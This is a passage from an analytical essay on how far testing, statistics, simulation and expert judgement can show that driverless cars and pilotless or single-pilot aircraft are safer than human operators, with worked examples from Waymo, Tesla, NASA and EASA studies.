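Littlewood's explanation is that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers fix them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

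### Why backup software may fail at the same time

Engineers often make hardware reliable by installing spares. If three computers each have a small, independent chance of failing, two are very unlikely to fail at the same time. It seems natural to do the same with software by having three teams write separate programs for the same job and using the output that at least two of the programs produce.

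Butler and Finelli point out that nearly all of the reliability calculated for three programs run together comes from assuming that their errors are independent. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system runs them once a second. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs, or once in about 93 million hours. Without that assumption, the same programs might never fail together, or might do so as often as once in 93 hours.

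An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson gives good evidence that separately written programs don't fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood gives a subtler reason, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Two systems for detecting pedestrians might use different code and still both miss someone in dark clothes on a wet night.

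Testing cannot rule out rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

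Redundancy is still useful, since experiments consistently show that several versions of a program are usually more reliable than one. But it is hard to know how much more reliable they are, and an engineer who wants to claim a billion hours between failures needs that number.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers know more about a system than how long it has run without failing. They have inspected the design, for example, and may have used a similar one. Bayesian methods combine this prior knowledge with test results. The analyst starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, then raises the probability of rates that fit the results and lowers the others.

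Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how little a test alone can add. If the analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. When t equals t₀ the answer is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a 1% chance of surviving the next 100,000.

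A more confident prior raises these odds, but to support a very strong claim, engineers would have to believe almost all of it before testing. Suppose they test a flight-control system for 10,000 hours and want to claim an even chance of a billion hours without failure. In this kind of calculation, their earlier knowledge would have to be equivalent to 999,990,000 hours of operation without failure.

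In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only one or two beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else, rather than choosing a probability for every possible failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one version that combines operating history with evidence that the software has no faults.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no fault that could cause a certain failure, and the program then runs for a year without that failure. For the remaining 10%, the assessor assumes whichever failure rate makes the program most likely to survive the first year and fail in the second. The chance of failure in the second year is then at most 2.6%, compared with 50% if the assessor had started by treating all failure rates as equally likely. If the assessor had been only 50% sure that the program had no such fault, the limit would be 17%.

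The reasoning is sound and the improvement is large, but the improvement depends on being able to defend the 90%. That may be possible for a simple program that engineers can check line by line, but it is hard to imagine for software that drives through a city and meets situations nobody listed in advance. Littlewood considers claims of perfection for complex systems unbelievable.

He suggests using the argument for a simple backup instead. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one behind it. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the two together fail at most once in a million demands:

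0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

The calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. It also assumes that the backup's imperfection is unrelated to the main system's failures, which is easier to accept than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The approach suits a reactor because the backup has one clear job, to shut the reactor down. An airliner in flight has no equivalent backup, because a system that could land it safely would not be simple.

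### Near misses and injuries as substitutes for deaths

Counting injuries or crashes, which are more common than deaths, also saves time. At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would pass the 95% test after 275 million miles without a death, 3.9 million without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Showing a 20% improvement with an 80% chance of success would take 11 billion miles for deaths, 161 million for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

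Waymo's injury results are strong for this reason. Its cars had 183 injury crashes, while the benchmark rate would give 1,024, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Near misses, such as emergency braking or passing very close to a cyclist, are even more common and could give a warning before anyone is hurt.

Common events help estimate rare ones only if the two rise and fall together. For human drivers, analysts can work out the usual ratio of near misses to deaths. Software may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. A car that brakes early and hard could have many near misses and few deaths. One that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian might record no near miss before a fatal crash.

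Waymo's own figures give a reason for caution. Over its 271.3 million miles, the benchmark predicts 58 crashes with serious injury or death, and the American death rates used above predict about three or four deaths, or roughly one death for every 13 to 19 serious crashes. Waymo has had three serious crashes, and its ratio would be far higher if Slotkin's count of two deaths is used.

These numbers are much too small to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, especially if other people caused them. But they do show that 95% fewer serious crashes doesn't necessarily mean 95% fewer deaths. Two deaths where people would have caused three or four is a reduction of a third to a half, and its confidence interval includes zero. The software's true effect on deaths may be smaller than its effect on injuries, because it cannot prevent every death that a speeding driver in another car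 causes.

### Simulations of fatal crashes

Simulation lets engineers test rare events without waiting for them to happen. According to techyes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023), Waymo simulated dozens of real fatal crashes that happened in Arizona over nearly a decade. In the simulations, replacing either car in a two-car collision with a Waymo car would have prevented nearly all the deaths.

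This is useful evidence that the software avoids mistakes that kill people today, but a collection of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle easily and software might not. Suppose software avoided 90% of the fatal crashes that people have but caused new kinds of crashes that killed one person per 100 million miles. It would do very well in the simulations but kill about 1.11 people per 100 million miles, slightly more than the 1.09 that human drivers kill.

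Engineers can simulate random traffic, bad weather and broken sensors to look for new kinds of failure. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was for Butler and Finelli. A million simulated aircraft flying in real time would cover three billion hours in about four months.

The harder problem is making the simulator realistic. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, it must include combinations of events that happen only once in hundreds of millions of hours, and they must occur about as often as they do in reality. Engineers know least about these events, so a long simulated run without a crash could mean that the software is safe or that the simulator is too easy. Engineers can reduce this doubt by checking whether the simulator correctly predicts the more common crashes and near misses on real roads, but that check provides less evidence about the rarest ones.

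### Safety cases and expert judgement

No single kind of evidence is enough, so companies and regulators combine several in a safety case. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether the software is ready, and it treats its crash record as a check afterwards.

Assessors of the software at the Sizewell B reactor had evidence from the way engineers wrote the program, from extensive testing and from a computer analysis of the code. About 46,000 demands without a failure would have supported, with 99% confidence, a failure rate no higher than one in 10,000 demands. Engineers ran about that many tests, but these did not represent the demands the reactor would really make, so the assessors could not use the simple formula. The computer analysis also could not handle some of the most complex code.

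The designers originally wanted to claim one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant showed that this was good enough. The process worked in the sense that the assessors refused the stronger claim. But the experts reached the figure of one in 1,000 by weighing very different kinds of evidence without a formula, and they had no reliable way to tell how much that evidence overlapped.

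Aviation has relied on similar judgements. Littlewood describes a 1992 standard for aircraft software that sets no numerical reliability target, because its writers did not trust the methods for measuring reliability. It instead tells engineers how to develop and check the software. Littlewood agrees that good development methods are necessary but finds no evidence that they guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

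The best argument for trusting experts is that they have often been right. Littlewood notes that airliners in service have been about as safe as their designers claimed before they flew. But equally competent engineers approved the software for Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which failed disastrously. He distinguishes how reliable a system is from how reliable anyone can show it to be in advance. Some software may already meet the billion-hour target, but its makers could not prove this before putting it into service.

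### New software and new cities

Mileage is useful evidence only if the software that drove those miles resembles the software in use today. Most updates probably make it safer, since companies fix the mistakes they find. But any change can introduce a new fault, and past results can't rule out a severe one. For critical systems, Littlewood recommends treating the program after each fix as a new one and counting only the experience since then.

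Under that rule, no single version of Waymo's software is likely to drive enough miles to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet drives about 51 million miles in three months. If one version drove all of those miles without a death, that would show only that its death rate was below about 5.9 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

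Injury crashes allow a much faster comparison. Human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's routes. If a new version of the software were as safe as Waymo's cars have been so far, about 1.3 million miles of driving would give a 79% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. The fleet covers that distance in less than three days.

Finding out whether an update has made the software worse takes longer. If an update raised the injury crash rate by half, analysts would need about 42 million miles of data, or around eleven weeks of driving by the whole fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A comparison with human drivers would not reveal the problem, because the cars would still be far safer than people. By the time analysts had enough data, the company might have replaced the software again.

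Restarting the count of miles after every update is very cautious. Engineers may change only one small part of the program, and it would make little sense to disregard 271 million miles of experience because of a new map display. Giving the older miles less weight is more reasonable, but how much less depends on what the engineers changed, which outsiders rarely know.

In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang tries to estimate how much weight past experience should get. The paper uses 648 crashes Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, when its cars ran three versions of the software. The reported crash rate, including minor incidents, ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Using a standard insurance formula, Jang gives Phoenix's own record a weight of only 0.46 after about 47 million miles, and takes the rest of the estimate from the average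 of the four cities. Austin's record, with about 7 million miles, gets a weight of 0.12.

Driverless cars have no crash record in a new city. Jang's model estimates their crash rate there from cities with similar streets, population and human crash records, but the 95% ranges are very wide.

| City | Reported crashes per million miles, 95% range |
|---|---|
| Denver | 0.2–3.9 |
| Boston | 0.1–8.3 |
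| Miami | 0.05–11.3 |

The middle estimates are all close to one crash per million miles, well below the rate in any of the four cities Jang studied. Rates that low are hard to believe, and probably result from leaving out the effect of the software version involved in most of the crashes. The width of the ranges is more informative than the middle estimates. Jang also found that four cities were too few to show whether the measure of similarity improves the predictions, and estimated that about twelve would be needed.

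The statistical theory sets an even stricter condition for moving software to new places. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, past reliability predicts future reliability only if the software will receive the same inputs, with the same frequencies, as before. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a hidden maintenance mode, which stops it doing its job. The program could run for years without receiving that combination, then move to a new customer where the combination occurs every few weeks. In another case, developers were confident that their software did not depend on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

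No two cities, or even two days in the same city, could pass that test exactly. Driving is also similar enough from place to place that experience in Phoenix must be some evidence of how well the software would drive in Denver. But snow, unfamiliar road markings or a different kind of tram could have the same effect as the hidden maintenance mode. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) similarly note that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads the company had mapped beforehand.

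Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that change as evidence comes in, with pilot studies and scheduled reviews, because they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever tests companies ran. A company could start in a new city with a small fleet and expand as its local record improved. In a city like Atlanta, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.44 injury crashes per million miles, a company would pass the 95% test after about 465,000 miles without an injury crash. Passing it for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death, about three times as far as Waymo has driven in any city.

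## Separating what the human contributes from what the machine does

An airline's accident rate reflects both its pilots and their automation, and a supervised car's record reflects both the driver and the software. Neither shows what would happen without the person. Supporters of automation often try to predict this by arguing that human error causes 80% of air accidents, 94% of road crashes and most accidents at sea, so removing people should remove most accidents.

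### Where the human-error percentages come from

For aviation, the NASA researchers Holbrook and Null quote the usual figure of "up to 80%" in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (2023) to criticise how people use it. They source it to a 2000 magazine article about US Navy aviation mishaps and a 2003 book on accident analysis. The figure for airliners seems to be lower. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, reports that the crew was a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft.

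The road figure comes from an NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators chose one "critical reason" for each crash, usually the last failure in the chain of events, and assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes. NHTSA cautioned that the critical reason was not necessarily the cause of the crash and did not establish fault. A US Coast Guard paper attributed 75% to 96% of ship accidents at least partly to human error.

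If driverless cars prevented 94% of the 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025, they could save about 34,400 lives a year. This estimate assumes that every crash involving a human mistake would have been harmless without it, that software would make no mistakes of its own, and that people never prevent a crash that software would have had.

The first assumption fails because most accidents have several causes. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, describe an Aeroperu Boeing 757 that took off with maintenance tape still covering its static ports, which supply air pressure to the instruments. The crew, flying at night, couldn't work out their true airspeed and crashed. An investigator could reasonably list the pilots' confusion as a factor, but software would have received the same false readings.

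Pilots are also easy to blame because they are often the last people who could have prevented an accident. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a University of Michigan report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) point out that investigators who work backwards from a crash tend to find fault with what the pilots did or failed to do. The resulting statistics leave out the times when pilots stopped a problem from becoming an accident.

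Accident counts don't reflect some of pilots' best work. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived, but accident statistics record the flight as a fatal accident with 111 deaths. Investigators later had other qualified pilots try the same thing in a simulator, and concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully.

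Flight 232 is one of 14 accidents that Sarter and colleagues chose because the crew had prevented something worse. This sample shows what pilots can do but not how often they do it. It also leaves out crews who turned a manageable failure into a crash. The researchers compared five accidents in which both engines had failed and found that the outcomes differed greatly, partly because of how the crews responded.

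### NASA's count of pilots' interventions

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes Uber's 2016 argument for pilotless air taxis. Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. The NASA researchers objected that Uber had looked only at what pilots did wrong. They compared this to the mistake of wartime analysts who proposed armouring bombers where returning aircraft had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

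A NASA team later put a number on pilots' successes in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the American pilots' union. According to ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The calculation combines three figures:

- from 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident;
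- pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights;
- human error contributed to 80% of accidents.

Pilots therefore managed a malfunction on 629,000 × 0.20 = 125,800 flights for each accident. Human error was involved in 80% of accidents, so there were 125,800 ÷ 0.8, or about 157,000, such flights for each accident involving human error. Using the 60% figure for airliners would raise this to about 210,000.

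The arithmetic is right, but the ratio compares accidents with managed malfunctions, most of which would not have led to disaster anyway. The 20% comes from trained observers who rode in the cockpit on ordinary flights. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), an FAA-sponsored study, describes it as the share of flights on which a malfunction was a threat to managing the aircraft's path. At that rate, a pilot who made 400 flights a year would deal with about 80 malfunctions. Yet Etherington and colleagues write that many pilots can go a whole career without experiencing a failure. Both statements can be true only if the great majority of the malfunctions in the 20% are too small for a pilot to remember as failures.

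NASA's figure is more useful when combined with the share of these malfunctions that would have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing.

| Malfunctions that would otherwise have ended in an accident | Accidents prevented for each human-error accident |
|---|---|
| All of them | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.16 |

Pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to as long as the share is above one in 157,000. That means saving about one flight in 786,000, or 48 a year at the 2025 level of 38 million flights. These are accidents of every severity, which are much more common than fatal ones. Pilots seem very likely to do at least this well, especially since the 20% leaves out everything they do about weather and traffic. NASA's broad conclusion therefore holds even after a large correction to its number.

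The conclusion still applies only to an aircraft on which neither a person nor software responds to the malfunction, and no one proposes to build one. Software would handle many of the malfunctions that pilots handle, and on modern aircraft it already does. To decide whether it should replace pilots, an analyst needs to know how many malfunctions pilots would recover from and software would not. Neither NASA's figure nor the accident statistics provide that number.

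In the FAA-sponsored study, an aviation working group found malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, but malfunctions were a factor in only 15% of the accidents it studied. If malfunctions made flights much more dangerous, even with a crew on board, they should be more common in accidents than on normal flights. Either most malfunctions are harmless, or crews handle them so well that the danger disappears. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is rough because the group examined only 26 accidents, of which 15% is about four.

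Replacing pilots also requires knowing what they do, which written procedures don't fully describe. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% stayed fully within the heights and routes of the published arrival procedures. Nobody knows how many of the deviations were sensible responses to weather or traffic and how many were sloppy. Software that followed the procedures perfectly would fly differently from most crews, and it isn't obvious whether that would be safer.

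### How well crews handle failures

Holbrook and colleagues say that pilots recover from most malfunctions seamlessly, but studies of more serious failures show worse results. Chandra and colleagues cite a review of 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal events, of which only 25 described situations the crew had handled well. Pilots did well in emergencies they had trained for but often met others for which they were poorly prepared. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because pilots have more reason to report an event that went badly than one they dealt with easily.

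Roelen and Wever examined 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000. They found an inappropriate response by the crew in 25% of cases with older aircraft and 4% with the latest ones. Better design may have helped pilots respond correctly, which would be an argument for improving cockpits before removing pilots. But the researchers judged every response against the manufacturer's manual, so pilots who followed different instructions from their airline could be counted as responding inappropriately.

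Technology can become more reliable without reducing accidents in which people mishandle its failures. In a 1998 study, aerospace industry groups found that engines had improved greatly over 20 years, but accidents in which crews mishandled an engine problem had not become rarer per flight. Crews must therefore have been mishandling a larger share of the remaining problems. One possible reason is that fewer pilots had started as flight engineers, who specialized in engine trouble.

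Chandra and colleagues studied 20 confidential reports by pilots and five well-known accidents. Pilots found it hard to decide when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land somewhere else. Experienced crews generally made sound decisions at the right time. Time pressure and a heavy workload probably made responses worse. The FAA chose the five accidents, and the researchers call some of their own inferences speculative, so the study is better evidence of why recoveries succeed or fail than of how often they do.

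To get better evidence, NASA and the FAA ran an experiment in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews from five airlines, flew from Denver to Albuquerque and dealt with six different failures. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) covers one of these, the loss of reliable airspeed. For each failure, six flights had two pilots working together, six had one pilot resting when the failure began, and six had a pilot flying alone. A resting pilot could return after two minutes.

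*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that every flight with a failure ended in a safe landing, even with one pilot. Pilots made errors in all three crew arrangements, and those flying alone made more than crews with a resting pilot. Lone pilots also had a significantly higher workload and dropped some tasks to cope. The participants generally considered it unacceptable for one pilot to handle a failure, although they had all landed safely.

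Two of the failures, a broken generator drive shaft and a hydraulic leak, show what the second pilot added. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues analysed the drive shaft failure in detail in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*.

| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive shaft: flights on which the crew ran the right checklist | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
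| Drive shaft: flights on which the cabin lost pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |

The difference in checklists could easily be luck, since two-pilot crews would do at least this well about one time in five even if the number of pilots made no difference. The delay after the hydraulic leak is stronger evidence, though for crews with a resting pilot, most of it was a two-minute wait imposed by the experimenters. One pilot flying alone was so busy with the leak that the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he switched on the working autopilot. The descent was within his clearance from air traffic control, but he hadn't expected it.

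Even two-pilot crews made serious mistakes. The cabin lost pressure on seven of the 18 flights with the drive shaft failure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks on only two of those seven. An aircraft can therefore land safely after a poor recovery, so counting safe landings overstates how well the crews performed.

The experiment removed one pilot but never both, so it measures the value of a second pilot more than the value of having any pilot. Europe's aviation regulator has also studied single-pilot flying and was not persuaded that it would be as safe as flying with two pilots. The experiment's sample is also far too small to measure the risk of rare disasters. Eighteen crews each facing six failures makes 108 flights. With no crashes in that many flights, the chance of a crash after such a failure could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the chance was no more than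 one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a crash.

### How good software must be at recovery

A simple model with invented figures shows why that small number matters. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a malfunction that will cause an accident unless someone or something responds correctly. Pilots fail to recover from one in 10,000 of these malfunctions. They also cause two accidents per 10 million flights by making mistakes when the aircraft is working properly.

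Over 10 million flights there would be 10,000 serious malfunctions. Pilots would recover from 9,999 of them, and the other would end in an accident. Pilots would also cause two accidents themselves, which is two-thirds of the total of three. Anyone who saw only the accident reports might expect software to cut accidents by two-thirds.

If software replaced the pilots and never caused an accident in an aircraft that was working properly, it would still have to handle the 10,000 malfunctions. To match the human crews, it could fail only three times, so it would have to recover from 99.97% of the malfunctions.

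| Share of malfunctions the software recovers from | Accidents per 10 million flights | Compared with human crews |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 33 times as many |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3.3 times as many |
| 99.97% | 3 | The same |
| 99.99% | 1 | One-third as many |

In this model, software that is right 99.9% of the time would more than triple the number of accidents. The model isn't biased against software, because software in it never makes pilots' other mistakes and so could fail to recover three times as often as they do and still match their overall record.

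In general, let f be the number of serious malfunctions per flight, q the share that pilots fail to recover from, and p the accidents per flight that pilots cause in healthy aircraft. If software causes b accidents per flight in healthy aircraft, the largest share of malfunctions it can fail to recover from without being worse than pilots is

q + (p − b) ÷ f.

With the numbers above and b = 0, this is 0.0001 + 0.0000002 ÷ 0.001 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. If the software caused one accident of its own per 10 million flights, it would have to recover from 99.98%.

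The percentage of accidents involving human error can even rise without making the software's task any easier. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, as Etherington and colleagues describe it, ice crystals or very cold water probably overwhelmed the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft while trying to make sense of conflicting instruments. An investigator could call this a sensor failure, an automation failure or a pilot error. If investigators in the model treated the one failed recovery as a pilot error, human error would be involved in all three accidents instead of two, but the software would still have to recover from 99.97% of malfunctions.

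The required percentage depends heavily on how often serious malfunctions happen. In the next table, human crews always have three accidents, two that they cause in aircraft with no malfunction and one that follows a serious malfunction. Only the number of serious malfunctions changes.

| Serious malfunctions | Share pilots fail to recover from | Share software must recover from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 flights | 1 in 100,000 | 99.997% |
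| 1 per 1,000 flights | 1 in 10,000 | 99.97% |
| 1 per 100,000 flights | 1 in 100 | 97% |

All three rows would produce identical accident statistics. Software would have to be almost perfect to replace the crew in the first row, while good software could plausibly do so in the last. So NASA was right to ask for data about flights where nothing went wrong. The 20% figure doesn't supply the missing number, because it mixes failures that could destroy an aircraft with minor ones.

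Engineers could let software fly and leave a person to deal with malfunctions. In the model, this would cut accidents from three to one if pilots stayed as good at recovery as before. But people who rarely fly by hand may lose the skill, as the working group behind the 20% figure warned. If pilots failed three times as often, at three in 10,000, the benefit would disappear.

Faulty sensors are a particular problem for both pilots and software. Airliners carry several sensors of each kind so that computers can ignore one that disagrees with the rest. In 2008, two of the three sensors measuring the angle of the airflow froze on an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany. The computers rejected the correct reading because the two frozen sensors agreed with each other. The aircraft stalled during a test, and the crew did not regain control. Etherington and colleagues suggest that skilled pilots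 can sometimes do better by checking the readings against other information, such as engine power and whether the aircraft is climbing. Software can make similar checks, and some newer aircraft estimate airspeed from other measurements.

### Cars with someone watching

More than 90% of American car crashes are thought to involve driver error, according to Scientific American's *Are Autonomous Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, but that figure doesn't show how often drivers avoid a crash. The essay gives one collision per billion chances and one per trillion as possible human rates. An analyst can compare software driving alone with human drivers without knowing which is right, by using crashes per mile, because the human figure already reflects the crashes people avoid. In a supervised car, crashes per mile don't isolate the software's contribution, because the person is still avoiding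 some of the crashes.

Unlike NASA's calculation, Google's early tests provided an estimate of what would have happened without the person. Google estimated from simulations that 13 of its test drivers' 69 necessary takeovers, about one in five, prevented a collision.

Those 13 contacts over roughly 424,000 miles of testing amount to 31 per million miles. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so the early software would have done much worse than people if nobody had been watching. The comparison is rough because some of the contacts might have been too slight to report.

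With a driver watching, the number of collisions depends on how many of the software's errors the driver misses. Suppose test drivers missed one error in 100. If the company then improved the software so that it made a tenth as many errors, but the drivers, with less to do, grew bored and missed one in ten, they would miss as many errors as before.

| | Early software | Software ten times better |
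|---|---|---|
| Errors that would cause a collision, per million miles | 31 | 3.1 |
| Share of errors the driver misses | 1% | 10% |
| Collisions per million miles with a driver watching | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Collisions per million miles with nobody watching | 31 | 3.1 |

The two cars have identical supervised records, and both look about 13 times better than ordinary human driving. Without a supervisor, one car would be far more dangerous than a human driver and the other slightly safer. The company could not detect this difference from any amount of supervised mileage unless it also studied what its supervising drivers had prevented.

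The missed share probably rises as software improves, though nobody knows by how much. Etherington and colleagues similarly suggest that the rarity of failures may add to pilots' confusion when one happens. Slow reactions are also a concern. Chandra and colleagues describe a simulator test in which a light aircraft's autopilot wrongly began to pitch the nose up. The 25 private pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to notice and respond, and all but one took more than three. A pilot at cruising height often has 10.5 seconds to react, but a car at 60 mph covers about 920 feet in that time, so a supervisor who reacted that slowly would be no help in most emergencies. Drivers who are already watching the road should react faster, so a supervised car's safety depends heavily on whether its driver is watching.

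Takeover counts alone are a poor way to compare companies. A cautious test driver takes over early and often, and a company can improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer or by testing on easier streets. Simulating what would have happened without the takeover removes much of this problem, but the result depends on how realistically the simulation predicts how other road users behave. The company usually runs the simulation itself, and it has an interest in showing that the driver can be removed.

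### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive per crash with driver assistance switched on, and compares this with a much lower figure for American drivers in general. Because a driver is supervising, a good result would support using the system with an attentive driver but would be only weak evidence about the software alone.

Even as a measure of driver and software together, such a comparison can have the same mismatches in roads and crash definitions as the robotaxi comparisons. Suppose a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety, its users do 90% of their driving on freeways, people in general do one-third of theirs there, and crashes are 2.5 times as frequent on other roads. The users' crash rate would still be 43% lower than average because of where they drove.

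The gap would widen further if the company then compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with all police-reported crashes. In the cities where Waymo operates, people have about 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with about 4.1 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study. Together, the two mismatches would make a system that prevents no crashes appear to prevent 77% of them. Newer cars and more careful owners could exaggerate the apparent benefit further.

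The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for its Autopilot system for road type and driver age, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Such a correction must rely on estimates of where Tesla's customers drive. A better test would compare the same owners in the same cars on the same roads, with the system on and off. But drivers may switch it off when the road becomes difficult, and the hardest miles would then count as human driving.

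Analysts also have to decide whether to attribute a crash to the driver or the software when the driver takes over moments before impact. Counting only crashes in which the system was on at impact would make the software look safer than it is, because it would leave out crashes that the driver took over too late to prevent. The federal reporting order avoids this by including crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For a fair comparison, the count of human-driven crashes should then exclude them.

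Tesla has run its robotaxis both with an employee on board to supervise and with nobody supervising from inside the car. Only the record without an onboard supervisor is evidence about driverless operation. Combining the two records could hide any increase in crashes after the supervisors left.

Detecting such an increase could take a while. In Austin, where Tesla launched the service, human drivers have about 3.5 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Suppose the supervised robotaxis had matched that rate, and removing the supervisors doubled it. Analysts would need about 2.6 million unsupervised miles to have a nearly 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if they knew the supervised rate exactly. The routes would also have to stay the same. A company would sensibly remove supervisors from the easiest streets first, and its crash rate could then fall even if the supervisors had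 been preventing crashes.

### Help from a distance

Driverless cars can still depend on people. Remote staff can advise a Waymo when its software can't interpret a situation, so its accident rate partly reflects their work too, though the software does nearly all the driving. Their advice can help a car get past a blocked lane but usually comes too late to prevent a collision two seconds away, so it is reasonable to credit the software with most of Waymo's low rate of junction crashes. Remote steering is different because a person controls the car directly and can prevent or cause a crash.

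Moving a person out of the vehicle also changes how well they can help. Sarter and colleagues describe an experiment in which two pilots flew difficult simulator flights either side by side or in separate rooms. Measured performance and workload were similar in both arrangements, but the separated pilots were less sure who was doing what and which actions the other had finished. They could still talk to each other and had only one aircraft to look after, while remote staff may have to help many vehicles.

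Sharing staff works well if vehicles need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each request help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes to handle. That is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 33 people busy. If a power cut makes every car request help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 200 people. Something like this happened to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Its cars could stop and wait for an answer, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

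## Removing pilots from aircraft

No airline carries passengers in an airliner without pilots, so nobody can calculate an accident rate for such flights. Regulators have to compare flying with and without a pilot hazard by hazard. They list what can go wrong on a flight, work out what the two pilots now do about it, and ask who or what would do that job if a pilot were removed. A new arrangement has to offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning it must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

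The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study two proposals for flying with fewer pilots, and published the main reports in June 2025. Both proposals keep a pilot in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours of cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

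According to EASA, commercial flights in Europe need two pilots at the controls if the aircraft is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats. The rules already allow one of them to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping properly. The first proposal would let a crew of two take turns sleeping this way.

### One pilot during cruise

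In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined about 25 situations that a crew might face in cruise, from a call to air traffic control to a bomb threat. In many of them, they found a task that only the second pilot does.

| Situation | What a second pilot at the controls does | Problem if that pilot is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying collapses | Notices and takes over | A machine has to notice, and someone has to wake up |
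| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Puts on a mask at once | May have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand and find a mask |
| An engine fails | Checks that the other pilot has identified the right engine | Nobody checks |
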